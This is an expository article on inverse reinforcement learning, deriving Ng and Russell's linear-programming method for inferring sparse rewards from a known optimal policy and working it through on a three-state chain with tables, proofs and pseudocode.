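# Inferring sparse rewards from an optimal policy by linear programming in finite Markov decision processes

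## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. It inverts reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, someone has observed the behaviour and wants to find the reward.

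In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) gives three algorithms for it. The simplest applies to a small world whose rules the observer knows completely. Many rewards would explain the behaviour, so the algorithm uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to pick one, favouring rewards that are zero in most states.

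### Markov decision processes and a chain of three states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each state s′ next. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The model also has a reward R and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

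*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists versions of the reward that depend on the state, on the state and the action, or on the state, the action and the next state. Ng and Russell use a reward that depends only on the state, so in a world with n states it is a list of n numbers.

A world with three states is small enough to solve by hand. States 1, 2 and 3 stand in a row, and the agent has two actions, left and right. Each action moves it one state in that direction, except that going left at 1 or right at 3 leaves it where it is. Every transition probability is 0 or 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The observed agent, which the IRL literature calls the expert, always goes right.

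"Always go right" is a deterministic policy, a rule that assigns one action to each state. The chain has eight such policies, with two choices at each of three states. We lose little by considering only deterministic policies, because every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

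The value function of a policy gives, for each starting state, the total discounted reward that an agent following the policy can expect:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after three moves counts for 0.9³ = 0.729. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 instead of growing without limit.

Suppose state 3 has a reward of 1 and the other two states have a reward of 0. Once the expert reaches state 3, it stays there and collects 1 at every step, so V(3) = 10. State 2 is one step from state 3, so V(2) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. State 1 is one step from state 2, so V(1) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

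To judge a policy one also needs to know what a deviation would cost. The action-value function gives the value of taking action a once in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

A policy is optimal when the action it picks in each state has an action-value at least as high as that of any other action. In state 1, going right has action-value 8.1 and going left has 7.29. In state 2, the values are 0.9 × 10 = 9 for right and 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 for left, and in state 3 they are 10 and 9.1. Going right has the higher value in every state, so it is optimal for this reward.

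### Linear programmes, the L1 norm and sparsity

A linear programme is the problem of finding the numbers that make a linear expression as large or as small as possible while satisfying a set of linear constraints. "Linear" means that the unknowns can only be multiplied by constants and added together, as in 3x + 2y, which rules out terms such as xy and x².

A small linear program might maximise x + 2y over non-negative x and y, with x + y at most 4 and y at most 3. These constraints define a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 3). The objective equals 0, 4, 7 and 6 at those corners, so the solution is (1, 3). Checking only the corners is enough. All points with the same objective value lie on a straight line, and as that line slides towards higher values, the last part of the region it touches is either a corner or a whole edge with a corner at each end. The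 same holds with hundreds of unknowns, as long as the constraints keep them all bounded.

One side effect is that solutions change in jumps. If the objective is x + cy, the solution is (1, 3) for every c above 1 and switches to (4, 0) as soon as c drops below 1.

The L1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values. For a reward on the chain it is |R(1)| + |R(2)| + |R(3)|. A list is sparse when most of its entries are zero, and a penalty on the L1 norm tends to produce sparse lists, unlike a penalty on the sum of squares. Suppose x + 2y must be at least 2. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 1), with a norm of 1, because a unit of y adds twice as much to x + 2y as a unit of x and adds the same amount to the norm. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), where both entries are nonzero, because raising x slightly above zero adds very little to the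 sum of squares and allows a smaller y.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article on IRL, likens Ng and Russell's penalty to regularisation in supervised learning, which penalises complexity to produce a simpler model. On this reading, a simple reward is one that is nonzero in only a few states, though it is not necessarily the reward the expert had.

### Russell's question and the narrower one

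Russell formulated the problem broadly in 1998. As reproduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, the task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of what it senses if needed, and a model of the environment if available.

Ng and Russell cut this down to something they could solve exactly. The observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The observer also knows the expert's entire policy, including what the expert would do in states it seldom visits, and takes for granted that this policy is optimal. Only the reward is missing. (Their third algorithm drops the assumption of a fully known policy and works from recorded trajectories, which they call the more realistic case.)

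Narrowing the problem this way removes noise and guesswork about the environment. It also removes the variety of circumstances in Russell's formulation, because a policy covers every state but only in one environment with one set of transition probabilities.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies IRL as inverse optimisation, a family of problems in which the solution is known and the objective is not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the idea back to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing the optimal policy.

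### What the reward is for

Ng and Russell gave two reasons for wanting to infer the reward. One is to find out what a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising, which is a scientific question. Economists had been doing something similar for decades. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing tax on new cars, then computed how the same people would behave under tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

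The other reason is apprenticeship, or teaching a machine a skill by demonstration. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, pedestrians, choice of lane and other factors, and a hand-written reward would need an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng admit that they can drive competently but could not write down a reward for "driving well". They report that in practice engineers tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

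One system can serve both purposes. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used those preferences to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

When the aim is to teach a machine, Ng and Russell favour inferring the reward over copying the policy because they consider the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The underlying argument, which Arora and Doshi attribute to Russell's 1998 paper, is that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies.

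Suppose the two actions in the chain swap effects, so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. An agent that copied the expert's policy keeps choosing "right" and gets stuck in state 1. An agent that knows the reward is 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere can plan again, and it goes to state 3.

Abbeel and Ng repeated the claim four years later and called it a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning. That seems the right word, since the example with the crossed wires depends on the agent having the correct reward to begin with.

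### Why matching the behaviour is not enough

This problem matters particularly to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats IRL as one way to obtain a reward from human behaviour, which is then used to train an agent. The agent looks for whatever scores highest under the inferred reward rather than replaying the demonstrations, even in situations the expert never showed. If the inferred reward differs in those situations from the intended reward, the one the expert is optimising, the agent will competently pursue the wrong thing.

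How much a wrong reward matters depends on its use. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a wrong reward is acceptable when IRL is used only for imitation and the reward helps with that, but not when the goal is to learn a person's real preferences. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is suited to imitation. It provably finds a policy that does almost as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, though they acknowledge that it may never recover that reward. Such a policy is enough for a machine that will only work where the expert worked.

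Cao and colleagues make the same point using the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules change when the conditions around them change. Forecasting what people will do under new conditions therefore requires knowing the specific rewards they face, and a reward that happens to reproduce their old behaviour may not be enough.

Recovering the intended reward means finding it up to a positive multiple and an added constant. Doubling every reward doubles every value, and adding 5 to every reward raises every value by 50 when γ = 0.9. Neither change affects any comparison between actions, so such differences do no harm, and no behaviour in any environment of this kind could reveal them.

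### Many rewards, one policy

But the remaining ambiguity is far larger than that. Each row of the table gives a reward that makes always going right optimal on the three-state chain.

| Reward in states 1, 2, 3 | Value of always going right, from 1, 2, 3 | What the expert would be after |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 8.1, 9, 10 | Only state 3 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 17.1, 19, 20 | The further right, the better |
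| 0.5, 0, 1 | 8.6, 9, 10 | State 3 most, but state 1 over state 2 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 50, 50, 50 | Nothing in particular |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing at all |

The first three rewards describe experts with different preferences, and no rescaling or added constant turns one into another. All three experts go right on the original chain. If state 3 were unreachable, the second would settle in state 2 and the third would return to state 1.

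The last row is a problem because its reward is zero everywhere. Every value is then zero and all actions tie, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. This holds for any MDP and any expert. If the only requirement is that the reward make the expert's behaviour optimal, an observer can meet it with the zero reward, without watching the expert.

Ng and Russell called the existence of this large set of rewards "degeneracy" and treated it as the key issue for all three of their algorithms. Arora and Doshi credit them with noticing it first, but Cao and colleagues trace the observation to Russell's 1998 paper. Watching the expert for longer would not remove the degeneracy, because the observer in Ng and Russell's version of the problem already knows the whole policy.

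## The rewards that make a known policy optimal

The five rewards in the last table are a small sample of those that make the expert's policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all such rewards, for any finite MDP and any expert policy. A reward makes the policy optimal exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities called the Bellman inequalities, and the rewards that satisfy them form the compatible set. The inequalities depend only on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert's policy.

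### The value of the expert's policy

The expert's policy fixes an action in each state, and so fixes the probability of moving from that state to each state. Let P* be the matrix of these probabilities, with row s giving the probabilities of moving from state s. For any action a, let Pₐ be the corresponding matrix for an agent that takes a in every state. Let R and V be the vectors of rewards and values, with one entry per state.

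The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For all states at once,

V = R + γP*V.

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP*)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Hence

V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R.

This last step needs the inverse to exist, and Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that it always does, because γ is less than 1. If there were no inverse, some list x, not all zeros, would satisfy x = γP*x. Each entry of P*x is a weighted average of the entries of x, so its absolute value is at most the largest absolute value in x. Multiplying by γ makes every entry smaller in absolute value than that maximum, so γP*x cannot equal x.

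The inverse also has a concrete meaning. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand it as the series I + γP* + γ²P*² + …, in which the t-th power of P* holds the probabilities of being in each state after t steps. Each entry of the inverse is therefore an expected number of visits to one state by an agent that starts in another and follows the expert, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. On the chain, the inverse looks like this:

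| Starting state | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each row sums to 10, the agent's total discounted number of visits. If R₁ is the reward in state 1, and so on, the first row gives V(1) = R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₃.

### From values to inequalities

In symbols, the expert's policy π is optimal when, for every state s and every other action a,

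R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The agent collects R(s) whatever it does next, so R(s) cancels, as Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a separate step. The factor γ cancels too. What remains is a comparison of expected next-state values, which for all states at once reads P*V ≥ PₐV, with the inequality holding entry by entry. Substituting the formula for V gives the Bellman inequalities:

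(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) inequalities, one for each way of deviating from the expert's policy for one step. The smallest left-hand side at each state is the margin, the gap in expected next-state value between the expert's action and the best other action. The inequalities require every margin to be at least zero.

The optimality conditions only cover single deviations, after which the agent goes back to following the expert. But if no single deviation helps, deviating repeatedly doesn't help either. Let V be the value of the expert's policy and P′ the transition matrix of a rival policy. If no single deviation helps, then V ≥ R + γP′V. Because the entries of P′ are never negative, we can substitute this inequality into its own right-hand side and get V ≥ R + γP′R + γ²P′²V. As we repeat the substitution, the term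 containing V on the right goes to zero and the other terms add up to the value of the rival policy. The expert therefore does at least as well as the rival from every starting state.

Conversely, if deviating once from the expert's policy in some state helps, an agent that deviates the same way on every visit to that state also beats the expert, so the expert's policy is not optimal. The inequalities are therefore necessary and sufficient for the expert's policy to be optimal. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) notes that when all of them are strict, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

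One row of (P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ lists how many discounted visits to each state the agent gains or loses by taking the expert's action once instead of a. Take state 1 of the chain. Going right leads to state 2, and the agent's discounted future visits to states 1, 2 and 3 are then 0, 1 and 9. Going left leaves it in state 1, and the visits are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. The difference is −1, 0.1 and 0.9, so going right replaces one visit to state 1 mostly with visits to state 3. The inequality requires that this change not lower the agent's total discounted reward.

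### The chain's three inequalities

Doing the same for the other two states gives the full list:

- State 1: −R₁ + 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃ ≥ 0
- State 2: −R₁ − 0.9R₂ + 1.9R₃ ≥ 0
- State 3: R₃ − R₂ ≥ 0

Testing a reward is now a matter of arithmetic. The table shows the left-hand side of each inequality for five rewards.

| Reward in states 1, 2, 3 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Always right is optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
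| 0, 0, 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 | Yes, and nothing else is |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.5 | Yes, and nothing else is |
| 0, −5, 1 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6 | Yes, and nothing else is |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, along with every other policy |
| 1, 0, 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | No |

The third reward is perhaps the surprising one, because the expert strongly dislikes state 2 but still goes through it. One visit gives a reward of −5, and state 3 then gives 1 at every step forever. From state 1, the discounted loss is 4.5 and the discounted gain is 8.1. With rewards of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 3, the policy is optimal for any reward in state 2 from −9 to 1. An observer who knows the complete policy therefore still can't tell whether the expert likes state 2 or strongly dislikes it.

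The last reward fails because an expert who values states 1 and 3 equally has no reason to leave state 1 and spend a step in state 2 without reward.

The inequality for state 2 is redundant because it is the sum of the other two. In terms of values, the three inequalities require V(2) ≥ V(1), V(3) ≥ V(1) and V(3) ≥ V(2), so values never fall as one moves right. Any three values in non-decreasing order therefore give compatible rewards through R = V − γP*V. For example, values of 1, 2 and 3 give rewards of −0.8, −0.7 and 0.3.

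Suppose we draw the three rewards independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Always going right is optimal for about 32 per cent of such draws, so in this small world, seeing the expert's entire policy rules out roughly two thirds of the possible rewards.

### Rewards that depend on the action

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, give the theorem for rewards that depend on the action as well as the state. The immediate reward no longer cancels, because different actions can earn different amounts. Let R* be the list of rewards for the expert's own actions, and Rₐ the list of rewards for taking a in each state. The value of the expert's policy is then (I − γP*)⁻¹R*, and the condition becomes

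R* − Rₐ + γ(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R* ≥ 0 for every action a.

R* − Rₐ is the immediate gain or loss from taking the expert's action instead of a, and the rest of the expression is the later gain or loss. If the reward depends only on the state, R* and Rₐ are equal and the condition reduces to the earlier one multiplied by γ.

The chain now has six unknown rewards instead of three, and the extra freedom makes the constraints too easy to satisfy. Suppose the expert's action earns a reward of 1 in every state and all other actions earn 0. The expert then collects 1 at each step, and any single deviation loses exactly 1. This works for every deterministic policy in every MDP, but the reward only restates the policy. If the two actions on the chain swapped effects, an agent with this reward would fail exactly like one that had copied the expert.

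The inequalities describe the compatible set implicitly: they provide a test that a proposed reward passes or fails. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts this with an explicit description, published by Metelli and colleagues in 2021, which generates the rewards directly. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes an explicit version with two ingredients, a list of values and a list of losses. For discounted problems one can write it as

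R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − L(s, a).

V can be any list of numbers. The loss L(s, a) is zero for the expert's action and can be any non-negative number for other actions. Under the resulting reward, the expert's policy has value V, and taking a once in s, then following the expert's policy, lowers the return by exactly L(s, a). On the chain, three freely chosen values and three non-negative losses determine all six rewards. If the reward may depend only on the state, V must satisfy P*V ≥ PₐV.

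### A cone with a line through it

All the Bellman inequalities have zero on the right-hand side, so positive multiples and sums of rewards that satisfy them also satisfy them. The compatible set is therefore a convex cone. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, prove that the same holds for continuous states and actions, under some smoothness conditions. They minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which only flips the signs.

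The small linear programme in the previous section also had a cone of this kind. For the objective x + cy, its solution was the corner (1, 3) whenever c was above 1. Someone who saw only that solution could conclude that neither coefficient was negative and that the coefficient of y was at least as large as that of x. Many objectives meet these conditions, and together they form the cone.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes IRL in the same terms. Each policy visits each state-action pair with some discounted frequency, and the total reward is linear in these frequencies. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. The compatible rewards are those for which the expert's point in this polytope maximises the total, and they form the normal cone at that point. This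 cone matches the set given by the Bellman inequalities when the agent may start in any state. If the agent always started in state 3 of the chain, the expert's actions in states 1 and 2 would not affect the expert's total, so more rewards would fit.

The cone contains every constant reward, whether positive, negative or zero, and these form a line through the origin. More generally, adding a constant to any reward changes no margin.

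1. Let **1** be the list whose entries are all 1. The probabilities in each row of P* add up to 1, so P***1** = **1**, and therefore (I − γP*)**1** = (1 − γ)**1**.
2. Applying the inverse to both sides gives (I − γP*)⁻¹**1** = **1**/(1 − γ). So a constant reward has the same value everywhere.
3. The rows of Pₐ also add up to 1, so (P* − Pₐ)**1** = 0. Replacing R by R + c**1** therefore adds c/(1 − γ) times zero to the left-hand side of every inequality.

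On the chain, (5, 5, 6) has the same margins as (0, 0, 1) because the coefficients in each of the three inequalities add up to zero. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats as trivial the corresponding fact that constant shifts do not change the optimal visit frequencies. The chain's compatible set is a wedge in three-dimensional space with two flat sides that meet along the line of constant rewards.

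A method that excludes only the zero reward can still return a constant one, which explains the policy no better. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. This rules out the zero reward but still allows a reward of 1/6 for each of the chain's six state-action pairs. They warn that a solver given only the optimality constraints may return such a reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties.

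Kamoutsi and colleagues add a condition that does exclude constant rewards. In a finite problem, it amounts to requiring that the losses from all single deviations add up to 1. A constant reward makes every loss zero, so it can't meet the condition. Adding a constant to a reward that meets the condition doesn't change the losses, so the new reward meets it too. The condition therefore leaves the reward's overall level undetermined, which is harmless.

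### When does a useful reward exist?

Nothing so far guarantees that the compatible set contains any rewards except constants. To determine when it does, Komanduru and Honorio treat each row of (P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ as a point in n-dimensional space. A reward R satisfies all the inequalities when every point lies on or to one side of the flat surface through the origin perpendicular to R. Whether such a surface exists depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

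There are three regimes, depending on where the origin lies relative to the hull. If the origin is in the interior (Regime 1), no non-zero reward makes the expert's policy optimal. If it is on the boundary (Regime 2), some non-zero rewards make the policy optimal, but never strictly, because another policy always ties with it. If it is outside (Regime 3), infinitely many rewards make the policy strictly optimal, even when rewards that differ only in scale are counted as one.

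Non-zero constant rewards fit every policy, so Regime 1, as Komanduru and Honorio define it, can never occur. This also follows from the geometry. The entries of each row add up to zero, as they did on the chain, so all the points lie in a flat slice of the space with n − 1 dimensions. Their hull therefore has no interior in the full space, just as a sheet of paper has no interior in a room. Komanduru and Honorio also prove, correctly, that a suitable surface exists if and only if some non-zero reward fits, but both conditions always hold.

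The repair is simple, and Komanduru and Honorio supply most of it in their 2021 paper. There they observe that the difference between two rows of transition probabilities always adds up to zero, and they construct their examples in n − 1 dimensions. If one judges "interior" and "boundary" inside the slice, the classification works, with "non-constant" in place of "non-zero":

| Regime | Origin, within the slice | Rewards that fit | Example |
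|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inside the hull | Only constant rewards | Right in 1, left in 2, right in 3 |
| 2 | On the boundary | Some non-constant rewards, none strictly | The same policy with a one-way door |
| 3 | Outside the hull | Infinitely many, strictly | Always right |

In the first example, an expert on the ordinary chain moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 but stays in state 3 if placed there. This policy is optimal only if state 2 is worth at least as much as state 1, state 1 at least as much as state 3, and state 3 at least as much as state 2. These inequalities form a cycle, so all three values must be equal, and only a constant reward makes them equal.

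The second example adds a door between states 2 and 3 that opens only towards state 2, so going right in state 2 leaves the agent there. The shuttling expert is now optimal only if states 1 and 2 have equal value and state 3 has at least that value. The reward (0, 0, 1) meets these conditions, but going left and going right tie in states 1 and 2, as they do under every other reward that makes the expert optimal.

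Six of the original chain's eight policies fall in Regime 3, one for each way of ranking the three values from lowest to highest. The other two, the shuttling policy and its mirror image, fall in Regime 1. The discount factor does not affect which regime a policy falls in. Every list of values comes from some reward, so the regime depends only on whether suitable values exist, and the condition they must satisfy, P*V ≥ PₐV, does not contain γ.

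Komanduru and Honorio also assume that none of the points is the origin. A point is at the origin when the expert's action and some other action lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. This happens easily in the grids of squares that IRL researchers often use in experiments. An expert who has reached a goal in the corner and wants to stay can push against either wall, and if moves never fail, both actions have the same effect. No reward on states can then make one push strictly better than the other. Counting the two pushes as a single action removes the tie.

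## Turning the choice of reward into a linear programme

The rewards that satisfy the Bellman inequalities form a cone, which includes constant rewards, which don't explain the policy. Ng and Russell choose a reward from this cone by maximising the sum of the margins over all states minus λ times the L1 norm of the reward, where the observer chooses the penalty weight λ. They also limit the absolute value of each state's reward to Rmax.

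Ng and Russell offer these criteria as heuristics, not as consequences of the assumption that the expert is optimal. As The Gradient notes, they accept that other criteria may be useful too. Komanduru and Honorio describe Ng and Russell's criteria as "choices made by the authors to enable a unique solution".

### Margins, a bound and a penalty

Constant rewards, including the zero reward, have zero margins everywhere, so maximising the summed margins rules them out whenever a compatible reward has a positive margin somewhere. According to The Gradient, the idea is that a good reward clearly distinguishes the expert's policy from other policies. No reward can do this for an expert who shuttles between states 1 and 2, because only constant rewards are compatible with that policy.

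However, scaling up the reward scales up the margins by the same factor. On the chain, the summed margins are 3.8 for (0, 0, 1), 38 for (0, 0, 10) and 380 for (0, 0, 100), so without the bound no reward is best. The bound fixes this by keeping every reward between −Rmax and Rmax. The lower limit is needed because without it one could keep lowering the reward in state 1 of the chain, and each unit would add 2 to the summed margins.

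The size of the bound hardly matters, and Zhu and colleagues tell users to pick any positive number. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies both its margins and its L1 norm by ten, so the solution for Rmax = 10 is ten times the solution for Rmax = 1. For the same reason, the L1 penalty can't replace the bound. If the margins of some compatible reward outweigh its penalty, scaling up that reward increases the surplus without limit.

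With the margins and the bound Rmax = 1 but no penalty, the solution on the chain is (−1, −1, 1). Every reward is at one of its limits, as if the expert disliked states 1 and 2 as strongly as it liked state 3. The margins are exactly double those of (0, 0, 1), because (−1, −1, 1) is (0, 0, 2) with 1 subtracted from every reward, which does not change the margins. The bound excludes (0, 0, 2) but allows (−1, −1, 1). The L1 penalty counts against this solution more than against (0, 0, 1), since their norms are 3 and 1.

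Brown University's course slides on the method (2024) list the unbounded reward as a problem to solve but present sparsity only as something one "may want". That ranking seems right to me, because the problem may have no solution without the bound. Removing only the penalty still leaves a solution, though one full of large numbers.

Written out in full, the penalised programme is:

maximise Σ min (Fₛₐ · R) − λ Σ |R(s)|

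subject to Fₛₐ · R ≥ 0 for every state s and every other action a, and −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax for every state s.

Both sums are over the states, and the minimum is over the actions other than the expert's. Fₛₐ is row s of (P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹, which contains the coefficients in the Bellman inequality for state s and action a.

The chain has only one other action in each state, so the minimum disappears and the summed margins are the left-hand sides of the three Bellman inequalities added together. With Rmax = 1, the problem is to

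maximise −2R₁ − 1.8R₂ + 3.8R₃ − λ(|R₁| + |R₂| + |R₃|)

with each reward between −1 and 1, subject to the same three inequalities. The table shows the objective for five compatible rewards.

| Reward in states 1, 2, 3 | Summed margins | L1 norm | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 | −3λ |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 − 1.5λ |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3.8 | 1 | 3.8 − λ |
| −1, −1, 1 | 7.6 | 3 | 7.6 − 3λ |

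The reward (0, 0.5, 1) ranks below (0, 0, 1) at every λ because it has smaller margins and a larger norm. The order of the others depends on λ, and the zero reward ranks first again when λ is large enough.

### Removing the minimum and the absolute values

The objective is not yet linear, because it contains minimums and absolute values. One extra variable per state deals with each.

We replace the minimum in each state with a variable t(s) and require t(s) ≤ Fₛₐ · R for every other action a. We then maximise the sum of the t(s) instead of the sum of the minimums. If the gaps to the two other actions are 3 and 5, t(s) can be at most 3, and maximising makes it exactly 3.

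To express the absolute value in linear form, we give each state a variable u(s) and require u(s) ≥ R(s) and u(s) ≥ −R(s). The objective subtracts λu(s), so maximising it pushes u(s) down to the larger of R(s) and −R(s), which is |R(s)|. We can also write R(s) = p(s) − q(s), with p(s) and q(s) both non-negative, and penalise p(s) + q(s). At the solution, at least one of p(s) and q(s) is zero, because otherwise subtracting the smaller from both would reduce the penalty without changing the reward.

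Both devices depend on the direction of the optimisation. If we minimised the margins instead, t(s) could fall without limit. Maximising works because the minimum of several linear functions is concave. Its graph is like a roof made of flat panels, with no lower peaks where a solver could get stuck. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a review of the wider field, describes the summed margins as a convex function of the reward, but they are concave, as maximisation requires.

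### Size, code and the matrix inverse

For n states and k actions, the linear programme has these parts:

| Part | Variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and their bounds | n | 2n |
| Bellman inequalities | none | n(k − 1) |
| Minimums | n | n(k − 1) |
| Absolute values | n | 2n |
| Total | 3n | 2n(k + 1) |

Zhu and colleagues count 2nk constraints because their software handles the absolute values. They tested the method on a 16 × 16 grid with five actions. Written out in full, this problem has 768 variables and 3,072 constraints. Solving it took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor.

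Requiring t(s) ≥ 0 shrinks the problem further. Every gap is at least t(s), so the Bellman inequalities become redundant. On the grid, 256 simple conditions then replace 1,024 inequalities. Zhu and colleagues mention that this requirement leaves the solution unchanged, but they keep the Bellman inequalities in their code as well.

Their code uses CVXPY, a Python package that accepts a convex optimisation problem in nearly the form one would write on paper and converts it for a solver. In outline, it does the following:

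```
H = inverse(I − γ P*)

for each state s and each action a other than the expert's:
    F[s,a] = (row s of P* − row s of Pa) × H

choose R and t to
    maximise    sum(t) − λ × L1norm(R)
    subject to  F[s,a] · R ≥ t[s]        for every s, a
                F[s,a] · R ≥ 0           for every s, a
                −Rmax ≤ R[s] ≤ Rmax      for every s
```

When the expert takes different actions in different states, the phrase "other than the expert's" has to be applied separately in each state. Zhu and colleagues do this by relabelling the actions state by state so that the expert's action always has the same label. If someone skips this step and compares the expert's action with every action, including itself, one of the gaps in each state is zero. No t(s) can then be positive, and for any λ above zero the program returns the zero reward.

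The slowest step in setting up the problem is computing the matrix inverse in the first line. Standard methods take on the order of n³ operations, so doubling the number of states multiplies the work by about eight. The computation is trivial for 256 states, but a 100 × 100 grid has 10,000 states, which gives an inverse with 100 million entries. Most of those entries are usually nonzero, even if each action leads to only a few neighbouring squares, because the inverse counts visits at all later times. Each inequality therefore involves the reward of nearly every state, which also slows down the solver.

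*Inverse Optimization* and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* both avoid the matrix inverse by keeping the values as variables. This adds n variables and the n equations V = R + γP*V, but leaves the solutions for R unchanged. The gaps become differences between expected next-state values. On Zhu and colleagues' grid, an action can lead to at most five squares, so each gap involves at most five values instead of up to 256 rewards.

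### The best other action or all other actions

The programme above counts only the gap to the best other action. Choi and Kim instead add up the gaps to all other actions, and the Brown slides use the same sum. The two objectives are identical when there are only two actions, as on the chain. When there are more, Choi and Kim found the sum more successful, because the original objective may fail if several policies are optimal.

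Suppose we add a third action to the chain, "hop", which has exactly the same effect as going right. The gap between right and hop is zero in every state, whatever the reward, so the smallest gap is zero in every state for every compatible reward. Only the penalty is left in the objective, and for any λ above zero the solution is the zero reward. If we add up the gaps instead, hop contributes nothing and left contributes as much as before, so the objective is again −2R₁ − 1.8R₂ + 3.8R₃ minus the penalty.

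Ties also arise between actions with different effects, so merging right and hop into a single action wouldn't remove them all. On an open grid with a reward in the far corner, going right and going up are often equally good. Under the intended reward, squares with such ties add nothing to the original objective, although going left or down there would be a clear mistake. The sum still counts those mistakes. Under both objectives, though, a reward can score higher by breaking such ties in favour of the route the expert happened to take.

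The sum can also increase without separating the expert's action from the best alternative. Suppose the expert's action has an expected next-state value of 10 and two other actions have values of 10 and 0. The smallest gap is 0 and the sum of the gaps is 10. Lowering the last value to −10 raises the sum to 20, but the expert's action is still tied with the best alternative. If the margins are meant to distinguish the expert's policy from other policies, the smallest gap is what matters, so the original objective is more suitable when there are no unavoidable ties. The sum is easier to compute because it is already linear and needs no t(s) variables.

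Adding up margins over states allows a similar trade, in which large margins in some states make up for zero margins in others. This may explain why, in Zhu and colleagues' grid experiment, the optimal policy computed from the inferred reward matched the expert's in only 94 per cent of states, even though the constraints make the expert's policy optimal under that reward. Apart from rounding errors, the two policies must choose different but equally good actions in the remaining states, about 15 of the 256. Komanduru and Honorio's hard-margin programme minimises the L1 norm while requiring every margin to be at least 1, which excludes such ties.

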